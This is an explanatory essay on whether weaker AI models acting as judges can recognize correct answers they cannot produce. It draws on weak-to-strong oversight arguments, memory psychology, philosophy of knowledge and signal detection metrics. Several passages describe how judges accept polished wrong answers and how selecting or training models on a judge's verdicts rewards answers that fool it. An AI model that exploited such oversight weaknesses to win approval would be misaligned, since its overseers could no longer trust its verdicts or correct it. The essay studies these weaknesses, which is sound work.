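# Can AI overseers recognize correct answers they cannot themselves produce?

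## The question and the argument it tests

A language model that cannot answer a question may still be able to tell whether someone else's answer is right. AI developers increasingly rely on this ability because they use models to check the work of other models, and the checker may be the weaker of the two.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club to illustrate how a model can have stored a fact and still fail to recall it. The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model gets the question wrong, but says yes when asked whether "Oasis" is correct. It has then correctly judged an answer it could not produce. This doesn't show that it knew the answer, because a model that says yes to every name would have given the same verdict.

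In this exchange the model acts as a judge, meaning a language model that decides whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is. "Oasis" is the candidate answer. Some judges also receive a reference answer to compare the candidate with, which makes the job far easier. A judge whose reference answer is "Oasis" can reject "the Smiths" just by comparing the names, without any knowledge of clubs or bands. The overseer is whoever checks an AI system's answers and acts on the verdict. Below, the overseer is usually a weaker AI model that also acts as the judge.

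AI judges with reference answers already grade on a large scale. Calderon and colleagues had a Gemini model grade more than four million responses from 13 language models, and when they compared its grades with those of a grader built on GPT-5, the two agreed 98.2% of the time. Other judges work without reference answers. Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes one such use in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). To measure how often a model misbehaves, Anthropic has a second model try to provoke it and a separate judge model score the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. Judges' verdicts are also used in training, where a wrong grade shapes the model itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that developers reward their models partly on the ratings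 of other language models in fields where no program can check the result, such as creative writing or the design of experiments.

### Producing an answer and recognizing one

In psychology, recall means producing an answer from memory when given only the question, and recognition means telling that a presented answer is correct. Machine-learning researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) illustrates this gap with the questions "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?"

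The gap is hard to measure because guessing produces a higher score on judging than on answering. A model that doesn't know the answer will almost never name the right band, but if it is shown a name that has an even chance of being right, it will give the correct verdict half the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract from the judging score the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict.

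It also matters whether the judge sees one answer or two. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of a basketball game from 2013, and that Alice is right. When they asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 outright for the scores of games from that period, it was correct half the time. When they showed it a score and asked for a verdict, it accepted 80% of the right scores (its correct acceptance rate) and 12% of the wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). Now let the model judge Alice's score and Bob's score separately. It will accept Alice's alone about 70% of the time and Bob's alone 2.4% of the time. In roughly 10% of disputes it will accept both, and in 17.6% neither. (These shares come from multiplying the two rates, which treats the two verdicts as independent.)

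A judge that must pick one of two answers only has to rate one above the other. It can do this while rating both as unlikely to be correct, and it will pick one even when both are wrong. So a good record at choosing between answers does not show that the judge would reject a wrong answer presented on its own.

To recognize a correct answer in the sense that matters for oversight, a judge has to accept it and also reject plausible wrong ones. A judge can sometimes do this without being able to produce the answer itself, and sometimes it can do both. Davidson and colleagues give an example of each case.

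| | Recognizes the right answer | Does not recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| **Can produce it** | The capital of France | A fact that has changed since the model first learned it |
| **Cannot produce it** | The scores of some basketball games from 2013 | The winning numbers of an old lottery draw |

Davidson and colleagues trained open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then continued the training with a different answer in place of the old one. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but accepted both the old and new answers when shown them. A model can therefore state the current fact without reliably rejecting the outdated one.

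Models learn neither to produce nor to recognize the lottery numbers, because too few texts repeat them. A judge can still say "yes" to such numbers, and that answer alone doesn't show whether it is based on knowledge. Weak-to-strong oversight, in which a less capable overseer checks or trains a more capable model, requires the stronger model's answers to be like the basketball scores, which a model can recognize but not produce.

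### How a judge can be right about an answer it could not give

One way an AI judge can recognize an answer it could not produce is by memory. The fact appeared in its training data, and the judge cannot recall it from the question alone but can when the proposed answer includes the name.

A judge can also work through an answer, even one it has never seen before. Few people can say offhand which two primes multiply to 8,051, but anyone shown 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. The Boardwalk question gives the judge much less to reason from. It might note that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club and that Oasis is a Manchester band, but the same reasoning would also support the Smiths.

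The judge may also reach a correct verdict by luck, or because the answer looks plausible. It might accept Oasis, for example, because the question was about a famous band and Oasis is one. A confident tone or a tidy explanation can also sway it.

Davidson and colleagues classify generation-verification gaps in a partly similar way. Their factual gaps depend on memory, and their computational gaps depend on working things out. They also describe aesthetic gaps, as when a reader can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it. In aesthetic cases, part of the judge's task is to assess the impression an answer makes. When a question has a right answer, that impression is only a clue, and a capable model can make a wrong answer as polished as a right one. We can therefore learn little about oversight from the number of correct verdicts unless we know how the judge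 reached them.

### The argument for weak-to-strong oversight

People want to use AI systems on problems that they cannot solve themselves, and on those problems they have no answer sheet. If a weaker but better trusted model could check the answers, they would not need one. For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. On the tasks that matter, checking an answer is easier than producing it.
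2. The overseer has this ability to check.
3. Its verdicts track the truth on the very questions it cannot answer.
4. They still do so when developers select or train a stronger model on them.

Leike and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, have both defended a version of this argument, though mainly for human overseers with AI assistance, not weak models judging alone. Most of their defense concerns the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

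Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, explicitly assumed that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They proposed training a reward model to learn from people's feedback how good an outcome is, then training an agent to score well on that model. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do tasks that people cannot do themselves. The paper makes an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, because anyone who can tell that "yes" is correct has already answered the question. Leike and colleagues expected the assumption to hold again if the user also demands an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

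Four years later, Leike defended the principle at length in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He observed that spectators at a football match can see who is winning without being able to play, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. His example from research is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. By his estimate, a paper takes more than a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet review committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Such agreement does not show that the reviewers were right. Leike wrote that this kind of evidence points strongly toward the principle holding for alignment research but does not prove it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claims outright that it holds for academic research, including alignment research.

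Christiano put the premise more bluntly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". The remark is part of a list that he described as mostly stated without argument. Leike himself lists exceptions to the premise, such as telling a genuine signature from a forged one. John Wentworth disputes it, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to this point.

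Even if checking an answer is easier than producing one for the same person or model, it may still be too hard for a weaker model overseeing a stronger one. In his 2022 essay, Leike argues that assisted humans have an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators", which does not cover an overseer weaker than the model it checks. Elasky and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 test. Working alone, Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and Flash 12.5%. Checking has to be enough easier than solving to make up that difference. Leike and colleagues hoped to keep the gap between overseer and model small by going in stages, with each trained agent helping people evaluate the next, more capable one.

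A judge can have a good average largely because of questions it could have answered itself, where its verdicts are least needed. GPT 5.4, for example, accepted 80% of the right basketball scores and 12% of the wrong ones, but it could state the score itself for half of the games. If it judged every proposed score correctly on those games, then on the other half it accepted 60% of the right scores and 24% of the wrong ones. Even under this least favorable assumption, the judge does better than guessing on the games it could not answer, but an overseer who trusted the averages would badly overestimate its accuracy on them.

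Selecting or training a stronger model on the judge's verdicts creates a further problem, because the judge no longer faces an ordinary sample of answers. Suppose a judge accepts 12% of wrong answers, and a model writes ten different wrong answers to one question. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that it accepts at least one, and a developer who keeps whatever the judge accepts will then keep a wrong answer. Training on the verdicts pushes the model toward such answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, but accepting a wrong one does more damage because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

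A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* used this to object to the whole approach, arguing that a process that rewards whatever looks promising to a reviewer also rewards whatever fools the reviewer. Leike conceded part of this in his 2022 essay, writing that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to produce.

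Although Christiano was confident about checking, he agreed with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimize as hard as possible. He placed most hope in reward functions that, unlike a fixed, weaker judge, get smarter alongside the model being trained. In January 2026, Leike still described overseeing models whose actions people no longer understand as an unsolved problem.

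## Recognition and recall in human memory

People often recognize an answer that they could not recall a moment earlier. Someone who has forgotten an acquaintance's name may pick it out at once from a list. Koriat (2000) explains such cases with a distinction that the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone drew in 1966 between available information, which memory still holds, and accessible information, which the person can retrieve right now. Accessibility changes from minute to minute. When Tulving had people study a list of words and then recall it three times in a row, they recalled only about half of the words all three times.

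People usually score higher on recognition tests than on recall tests. Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968) lists two standard explanations. One is that a recognition test offers fewer alternatives, so guesses succeed more often. The other is that recognition requires less information. For example, someone who remembers only that a philosopher's name was long and began with K cannot produce "Kierkegaard", but can pick it out from a list that also contains Hume and Locke.

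### Searching and checking

Unlike the previous two explanations, generate-and-recognize theory describes how people search their memories. John Anderson and Gordon Bower set out an influential version in 1972, and Walter Kintsch developed another.

Suppose a person studies a list containing the word "water". They already know the word, so they only have to learn that it was on this list, and the theory assumes that memory stores a marker recording this. To recall the list later, they first search memory by following associations from one word to the next until candidates such as "river", "lake" and "water" come to mind. They then check each candidate for the marker and report the ones that have it. In a recognition test, the experimenter supplies the word, so the person only has to check for the marker.

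Let *s* be the probability that the search turns up a studied word, and *c* the probability that the word passes the check once it has come up. In the simplest version of the theory, *c* is the same in both tests:

- Probability of recall = *s* × *c*
- Probability of recognition = *c*

If the search finds half of the words and the check passes 80% of the words it is given, the person will recall 40% of the list and recognize 80%. Because *s*, the fraction of words the search finds, cannot exceed 1, recall can never be better than recognition.

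The theory also explains why people recall common words better than rare ones but recognize rare words better than common ones. Common words come to mind easily during the search, but people have seen them in so many other places that it is hard to tell whether they were on the list. Similarly, McDaniel and Bugg (2008) say that thinking about how the words on a list relate to each other guides the search, while thinking about each word individually helps people tell listed words from unlisted ones.

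### Words that people could recall but not recognize

If recall already includes the check, anyone who can recall a word should recognize it. Tulving tested this in 1968. Sixteen students learned 48 pairs of words, such as TOOTH-ACHE and AIR-PORT, until they could give the second word of every pair in response to the first, twice in a row without a mistake. They then received an alphabetical list of the 48 second words mixed with 48 new ones, and ticked the words they had learned, with no time limit. On average, they missed 4.6 of the 48 words they had just recalled perfectly, and wrongly ticked fewer than one new word.

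Tulving attributed the result to the different cues in the two tests. In the recall test, the students saw AIR and had to say PORT. In the recognition test, they saw PORT alone, which could just as well suggest a harbor. He argued that recall cannot be better than recognition when the cues are identical, and that the students would have been at least as good at recognizing PORT as at recalling it if AIR had appeared beside it.

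Tulving and Donald Thomson produced a much larger failure in 1973. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the four stages of their experiment:

1. People studied pairs such as whisky-WATER. They had to learn the word in capitals and knew that the other word might help them later.
2. They saw a new word with a strong link to the target, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. Often one of the six was "water".
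3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they remembered from the capitals in the first stage.
4. They saw the original cue, "whisky", and tried to recall the word that had gone with it.

People recalled 63% of the targets from the original cues, but recognized only 24% of the targets they had written down themselves in the second stage. They had produced the correct words but failed to recognize most of them. The two percentages have different bases, since people could only circle targets they had happened to write, but that does not account for such a large gap.

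Tulving and Thomson drew from this the principle of encoding specificity: "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective". A cue helps only if the information in it was part of what the person stored at the time. For example, people who study the pair whisky-WATER store something about a drink. The cue "whisky" helps them recall that memory, but the word "water" doesn't when it is presented as something found in a lake.

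The failure also varied widely from word to word. Hannon and Craik report that people recognized some words, such as QUEEN and STUPID, more than half the time, and never recognized others, such as COLD and WATER, although at least 13 people had written down each of these. They suspected that people recognize a word when its meaning in the first stage fits its meaning in the second. To test this, they gave 60 people word pairs that were similar, contrasting or unrelated in meaning. The table shows the share of written-down targets that people recognized.

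| Pair studied in the first stage | Target written in response to a similar word ("female") | Target written in response to a contrasting word ("man") |
|---|---|---|
| Similar (milkmaid-WOMAN) | 46% | 46% |
| Contrasting (groom-WOMAN) | 32% | 53% |
| Unrelated (floor-WOMAN) | 27% | 36% |

If the idea is right, the figures should be high where the two relations match and low where they conflict. The 32% for contrasting pairs followed by a similar word fits, but the 46% for similar pairs followed by a contrasting word is too high. Hannon and Craik concluded that the meaningfulness of the pair also matters, because a meaningful pair gives people more to store about the target, which makes it easier to recognize later in any context.

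Defenders of generate-and-recognize theory replied that memory may have separate entries for water as a drink and water as a place to swim. "Lake" would then lead to the wrong entry, and the check would find no marker because the marker is on the other one. Evidence from names supports this explanation. People show the usual failure to recognize what they can recall for common surnames such as Cooper, but the failure rate is only 1.4% for names that belong to one well-known person, such as Kierkegaard. But Tulving and Olga Watkins reported in 1977 that people also fail to recognize recallable words that have a single meaning. McDaniel and Bugg conclude that the theory remains viable with suitable modifications. The simple claim that the check always works equally well once the right item is in view has not held up.

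Someone judging an answer normally sees the question too, so they still have the cue that would support recall. Tulving's argument implies that, in this case, they should recognize the correct answer at least as well as they would recall it.

### Two ways to recognize something

So far the check has been a single step, in which a person finds the marker or doesn't. Many psychologists now think the check can happen in two different ways. In George Mandler's well-known example from 1980, a man on a bus sees a face he is sure he knows, but he cannot say from where. After some thought he realizes that it is the butcher from the supermarket. At first he has only familiarity, a sense of having seen the face before. When he places it, he has recollection, meaning he has retrieved specific information about the person.

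*The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002) reviews thirty years of research on theories of this kind. Yonelinas (2001) explains that familiarity can separate things a person has met from things they have not, but only recollection can separate two equally familiar things that come from different sources.

Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia, can judge better than chance how recently they saw something, but they tend to judge items they saw often as recent and items they saw recently as frequent. They seem to base both judgments on one general sense of familiarity. People with normal memories can recollect particular occasions, which lets them judge recency and frequency separately.

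The theory has critics, partly because models with a single scale of memory strength can also account for some results from tests in which people recognize individual items. Those models do less well when people have to remember which items went together or where each came from. Some of the evidence for the theory has also been questioned. *Recollective experience in word and nonword recognition* (Gardiner and Java, 1990) asked people whether they remembered seeing an item or just knew that they had, and found that real words produced more "remember" answers and invented words more "know" answers. Haaf and colleagues could not replicate this crossover in 2020. Their result casts more doubt on one way of measuring the two processes than on the distinction between them, and Yonelinas (2022) still concludes from behavioral and brain studies that the processes are separable.

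### Measuring recollection and familiarity

A correct "yes" on a recognition test can come from recollection or familiarity, and the answer alone doesn't show which. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced the process dissociation procedure to estimate how much each contributes. It compares a test in which the two processes lead to the same answer with one in which they lead to opposite answers.

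Suppose people read one set of words and hear another. In the inclusion test they should say "yes" to any word from either set. In the exclusion test they should say "yes" only to words they heard, so a person who recollects reading a word will reject it. For a word that was read, let *R* be the probability that a person recollects reading it, and *F* the probability that it feels familiar enough for them to say "yes". Jacoby assumed recollection and familiarity are independent.

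In the inclusion test, people say "yes" to a word they read if they recollect it, or if they don't recollect it and it feels familiar:

Inclusion = *R* + (1 − *R*)*F*

In the exclusion test, they say "yes" to such a word, which is a mistake, only if it feels familiar and they fail to recollect where it came from:

Exclusion = (1 − *R*)*F*

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *R*, and dividing the second by (1 − *R*) gives *F*:

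*R* = inclusion − exclusion

*F* = exclusion / (1 − *R*)

If a person says "yes" to 70% of the words in the inclusion test and to 30% in the exclusion test, then *R* is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and *F* is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. If a second person also says "yes" to 70% in the inclusion test, but to 60% in the exclusion test, then *R* is only 0.10, and *F* is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. Both people would get the same score on an ordinary recognition test, although the first recollects four times as many words.

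The estimates depend on people being equally willing to say "yes" in both tests. If the first person is more cautious in the exclusion test, and *F* falls from 0.50 to 0.30 there, their exclusion score will be 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. The formula then gives an *R* of 0.52 instead of the true 0.40. Experimenters can try to keep caution the same across the two tests, or correct for it with signal detection theory, which separates a person's willingness to say "yes" from their ability to tell old items from new ones.

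### How familiarity misleads

Familiarity can make people accept false claims. *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989) showed this with names. The researchers chose names that most students knew were famous without being able to say what the person had done, such as Satchel Paige and Christopher Wren, and matched them with invented or obscure names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf.

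In their first experiment, 64 students read aloud a list of names, half famous and half nonfamous, and later judged whether these and other names were famous. Reading a famous name earlier raised the chance that a student would call it famous from about 51% to 66%, and reading a nonfamous name raised that chance from about 14% to 25%. The students were no better at telling famous names from nonfamous ones, but someone who looked only at the results for famous names would have concluded that reading the list had taught them who was famous.

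The second experiment set recollection against familiarity. Forty students read a list of names aloud and then learned that none of the names was famous. A student who remembered a name from the list could therefore be certain that it was not famous. Half of the students had given the list their full attention, while the other half had also been listening for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits as they read.

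| | New nonfamous names judged famous | Nonfamous names from the list judged famous | Names from the list recognized in a later memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 31% | 19% | 63% |
| Divided attention | 17% | 27% | 30% |

Students who had paid attention used their memory of the list to reject the names on it, so they called those names famous less often than new nonfamous names. Distracted students called the listed names famous more often than the new ones. They often forgot that a name had been on the list, but it still felt familiar, and they mistook that familiarity for fame.

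Distraction might have done this by making the names feel more familiar, or only by removing the recollection that would have corrected the error. The exclusion formula can help distinguish these explanations. If we estimate *R* by the share of names recognized in the memory test, *F* for names from the list is 0.19 / 0.37 = 0.51 with full attention and 0.27 / 0.70 = 0.39 with divided attention. For new nonfamous names, the same correction gives 0.31 and 0.19. In both groups, reading a name added 20 percentage points to the chance that a student who did not recognize it from the list would call it famous, so familiarity grew by the same amount, and the groups differed in recollection and general caution. The figures are rough because, as Jacoby and colleagues point out, people probably recognize more names when tested on recognition than when judging fame.

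Distracting people during the fame test had almost the same effect as distracting them while they read the list. People can therefore have the information they need to reject a false answer and still accept it, because retrieving that information takes attention. Buchli (2019), in *False fame effects emerge following an internal context shift*, notes that people also call more of the listed names famous after 24 hours than immediately, because they forget where they saw the names but still find them familiar. Buchli found that changing people's mental context with a daydreaming task can have the same effect, and that restoring the original context removes it.

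Memory can also produce a wrong answer when the test isn't misleading. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) gave people lists of twelve words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that were all related to a missing word, in this case "sleep". People recalled the missing word 40% of the time and later recognized it with high confidence. Recall and recognition failed together because the associations that brought "sleep" to mind also made it seem like a word from the list.

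### Repeated claims seem truer

Repetition has a similar effect on whole statements. People tend to rate a claim as more truthful if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process and people take this ease, or fluency, as a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants, published between 1977 and 2025.

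In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to participants who knew the correct fact. Psychologists had long assumed that knowledge limits this effect, so that nobody would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean just by reading it twice. The study established what people knew from published norms and from a knowledge test after the experiment.

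To find out how this could happen, Fazio and colleagues compared two models. In one, people first look for relevant knowledge and rely on fluency only if they find none. In the other, fluency can determine their answer before they look. Suppose a person reads a false statement for the second time. If they looked for the correct fact, they would retrieve it 60% of the time. When fluency could affect their answer, it would sway them 20% of the time. Otherwise, they would guess "true" half the time.

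- **Knowledge first:** They reject the statement in 60% of cases. In the remaining 40%, fluency leads them to accept it a fifth of the time (8%), and guessing leads them to accept it in half of the rest (16%). They accept it 24% of the time in all.
- **Fluency first:** They accept the statement at once in 20% of cases. In the remaining 80%, they retrieve the fact and reject the statement 48% of the time, which leaves 32% in which they guess, and half of those guesses are "true" (16%). They accept it 36% of the time in all.

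The extra 12 points are cases in which the person could have retrieved the correct fact but didn't try to. The model in which people rely on fluency before trying to retrieve what they know fitted the data better. So a person can accept a false statement and then, a few minutes later, correctly answer a question about the same fact.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found that the effect can disappear when people think about accuracy when they first encounter a claim. But simply motivating people may not be enough. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a motivational cue made no difference, and participants rated repeated claims as more accurate even when they had the knowledge to judge them.

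### The feeling of knowing

People who cannot recall an answer often have a feeling about whether they would recognize it. In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) tested whether that feeling is accurate. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, he had people try to answer questions from memory, judge for each one they failed whether they would know the answer if they saw it, and then take a multiple-choice test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) quote one of the questions, which had Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as its options. Someone who had merely failed to think of Jupiter would find the multiple-choice version easy.

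Hart found that the feeling was relatively accurate, since people were more likely to recognize the answers they had expected to recognize. Koriat (1995) notes that many later studies have replicated the result. Nelson and colleagues found that the feeling also predicts how easily people relearn a forgotten answer.

Koriat (1993), in *How do we know that we know?*, argues that when people feel they know an answer they cannot recall, they are judging from whatever comes to mind while they search, not detecting the answer in memory, and that they cannot separate the correct material from the incorrect. Someone trying to think of the capital of Australia may remember Sydney, its harbor and its opera house, and these memories will strengthen the feeling of knowing without helping them recall Canberra. The feeling is usually right because most of what people retrieve about a question is correct,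 but it can be strong and misleading on questions that tend to bring the wrong things to mind.

Nelson and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. When people gave no answer, those with a stronger feeling of knowing had usually searched for longer before giving up. When people gave a wrong answer, this relation disappeared or reversed.

### From word lists to facts and problems

Most experiments on recognition and recall use lists of words, a practice that Crump Lab's *Memory II* connects to older research on how people learn verbal associations. These experiments test episodic memory, which is memory for particular events. Everyone in Tulving and Thomson's study knew the word "water", but they failed to recognize that it had been on the list. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory from semantic memory, which is general knowledge of the world, such as which city is the capital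 of Australia.

Familiarity is a more reliable guide in list experiments than in questions about general facts. In a list experiment, the foils (the wrong answers that people should reject) are usually words they have not seen that day, so a word that feels unusually familiar was probably on the list. With general facts, a wrong answer can be more familiar than the right one. Many people outside Australia have seen the name Sydney far more often than Canberra, and if they go by familiarity they will choose the wrong capital.

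Recollection also means something different for factual questions. In a list experiment, it means retrieving something about the occasion on which the person saw the word. Few people remember when they learned that Canberra is Australia's capital, but they can instead retrieve a specific fact that bears on the answer, such as that Australia's parliament sits there. Researchers cannot apply process dissociation unchanged to such questions, because it measures recollection by asking people to reject items from a particular source.

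The studies of false fame, illusory truth and the feeling of knowing come closer, since their questions are about people and facts in the wider world. But Jacoby and colleagues deliberately made their fame test depend on familiarity. They picked famous people whose achievements most students could not name, and told the students that they would not have to describe what anyone had done. People have more chances to use what they know in an ordinary quiz, so the false fame effect may well be smaller there.

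None of this work measures how well people check a solution by working through it, such as by multiplying proposed prime factors to see whether they give 8,051. The accuracy of that check depends on whether people know how to multiply and do it without error, and memory tests that use word lists don't measure either.

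## When a correct verdict shows knowledge and when it is a guess

A verdict shows knowledge only if the judge would have given a different one had the answer been wrong. If a judge accepts "Oasis" as the band that played at the Boardwalk but would have accepted any other band's name, its verdict doesn't show that it knows who played there.

Philosophers call this requirement the sensitivity condition. Robert Nozick proposed it in 1981. In his version, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a person knows something by a certain method only if they would not believe it by that method if it were false. *The resilience of sensitivity*, by Becker and Black, describes the underlying idea as a capacity to tell situations where a claim is true from those where it is false. Nozick added a second condition, adherence, which says that the person would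 believe the claim if it were true. A judge needs to meet both conditions, because it could avoid accepting wrong answers by rejecting every answer, including the correct ones.

Lotteries show why the condition is attractive. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* points out that someone who believes their ticket will lose, just because the chance of losing is 99.99%, doesn't seem to know it, even if they are right. They would have believed the same about the winning ticket. A judge that accepts an answer only because the model that wrote it is usually right has the same problem.

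A standard objection is that the condition rules out too much. *Where Sensitivity Don't Work* (Dacela, 2017) discusses a case that the philosophers Jonathan Vogel and Ernest Sosa used against it. Sam drops a trash bag down the chute in her building and, moments later, believes it is in the basement. Most people would say she knows this. But if the bag had got stuck on the way down, she would still have believed it, so her belief is not sensitive.

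This is a good reason to doubt that all knowledge has to be sensitive. It matters much less for oversight, because an overseer consults a judge to find failures, such as a bag that got stuck, and Sam's belief doesn't help find them, however well founded it is.

Nozick accepted that his condition does not cover mathematical truths. The product of 83 and 97 has to be 8,051, so it makes little sense to ask what a judge would have believed if it were different. Duncan Pritchard, who defends a rival condition, suggests asking whether the same method would have led the person to believe some other claim that is false. An experimenter can test a judge this way by keeping the question and swapping in a wrong answer, such as 83 and 87 as the factors of 8,051. The swap also works for historical facts, which an experimenter cannot change.

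One swap is weak evidence that a judge knows the answer, since a judge that guesses will reject the wrong answer half the time. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, restates Nozick's two conditions as the probability that a person believes a claim if it is true and the probability that they don't believe it if it is false. For a judge, these are the correct acceptance rate and one minus the false acceptance rate. In Roush's account, how high the probabilities must be depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A developer who can tolerate discarding good answers, but not training on bad ones, should insist on a very low false acceptance rate.

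### Three judges that can be right without knowing the answer

A judge that accepts everything fails the test completely, but this may be because the developer asked it the wrong question rather than because it lacks knowledge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for people whose applications had failed. One family was ineligible for public housing both because its assets were above the limit and because it owned a suitable home. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed it would fail again. Judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, a strong judge could identify the ones that would not.

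A judge that can rule out two of four options but cannot choose between the other two picks the right answer half the time. It will reject either option it can rule out, but it will accept the remaining wrong option as readily as the right one.

The usual correction for guessing does not describe this judge well. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random from all *m* options. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its accuracy *a* will be *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*, and solving for *k* gives:

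*k* = (*a* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

At 50% accuracy on four options, the formula gives 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. That implies the judge knows a third of the answers, but the judge actually has partial knowledge of every question and full knowledge of none.

The hardest case is a judge that recognizes only one of the options. Given Oasis and three bands it has never come across, it picks Oasis because it recognizes the name. On a test where the familiar name is always correct, it would score 100%, even after correcting for guessing. But if the Smiths replaced one of the unknown bands, the judge would have to guess between two familiar names. And if the right answer were one of the unknown bands, it would still pick Oasis and be wrong every time. No statistic calculated from the original test can reveal this weakness, because none of the test's questions expose it.

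### Telling answers apart and being willing to accept them

Two judges who are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones can still accept very different numbers of answers if one is more lenient. Signal detection theory measures ability and leniency separately. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* applies the theory to witnesses who see a single suspect. The suspect's face produces a memory signal, and the witness makes an identification if the signal is stronger than a threshold called the decision criterion. Guilty suspects produce stronger signals on average than innocent ones, but the two ranges overlap, so any criterion leads to some mistakes.

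The same model fits a judge that sees one candidate answer at a time. Suppose it receives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right and 300 wrong. It accepts 95% of the right answers (665) and 80% of the wrong ones (240). The distance between the average signals for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, is called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(correct acceptance rate) − *z*(false acceptance rate)

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Since 95% of the curve lies below the point 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, *z*(0.95) is 1.64. For this judge, *d′* is 1.64 − 0.84, or about 0.8. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a *d′* of 0. (If it accepts literally everything, the formula breaks down, because *z*(1) is infinite.)

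The criterion, *c*, is minus one half of the sum of the same two *z* values. It is zero for a neutral judge, positive for a strict one and negative for a lenient one. Here it is −1.24, which is very lenient. For comparison, GPT 5.4's verdicts on basketball scores, with rates of 80% and 12%, give a *d′* of 2.0 and a slightly strict criterion of 0.17.

When the judge picks the stronger of two signals, one from a right answer and one from a wrong one, the criterion no longer matters. The difference between two independent signals has an average of *d′* and a standard deviation of √2, which gives:

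Accuracy between two answers = Φ(*d′*/√2)

Φ is the share of the normal curve below a given point. For the example judge, Φ(0.57) is 0.715, so although it accepts four out of five wrong answers, it would still pick the right answer from a pair about 71% of the time.

That prediction assumes that the signals follow normal curves of equal width. If the judge instead knew the correct verdict for 15% of answers and said "yes" to 94% of the rest, it would still accept 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. But it would pick the right answer from only 64% of pairs. Developers who want to use a judge to compare answers should therefore test it on comparisons.

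The instructions a judge receives can change how lenient it is without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade 600 answers to very difficult questions. The judges saw reference answers, so their average accuracy of 96.5% does not show how well they would do without them. With minimal instructions, 81.3% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. With long, detailed instructions, that share fell to 52.4%, but accuracy hardly changed.

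### Scores that reward saying "yes"

The example judge gives the correct verdict on 725 of the 1,000 answers. Its accuracy of 72.5% is only 2.5 percentage points higher than the 70% it would get by accepting every answer.

F1, a common score in machine learning, obscures the problem even more. It is the harmonic mean of the correct acceptance rate and precision (the share of accepted answers that are right). The judge's precision is 665/905, or 0.73, so its F1 is 2 × 0.73 × 0.95 / (0.73 + 0.95), or 0.83.

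Suppose a judge accepts everything and a share *p* of the answers is right. Its correct acceptance rate is 1 and its precision is *p*, so:

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

When 70% of the answers are right, the formula gives 0.82, almost the same as the example judge's score. This score falls as right answers become rarer, from 0.95 when 90% are right to 0.67 when half are and 0.18 when only 10% are. A low F1 on hard questions may therefore mean only that fewer of the answers were right.

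Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Here those shares are 95% and 20%, so balanced accuracy is 0.575. A judge that accepted everything or tossed a coin would get 0.5.

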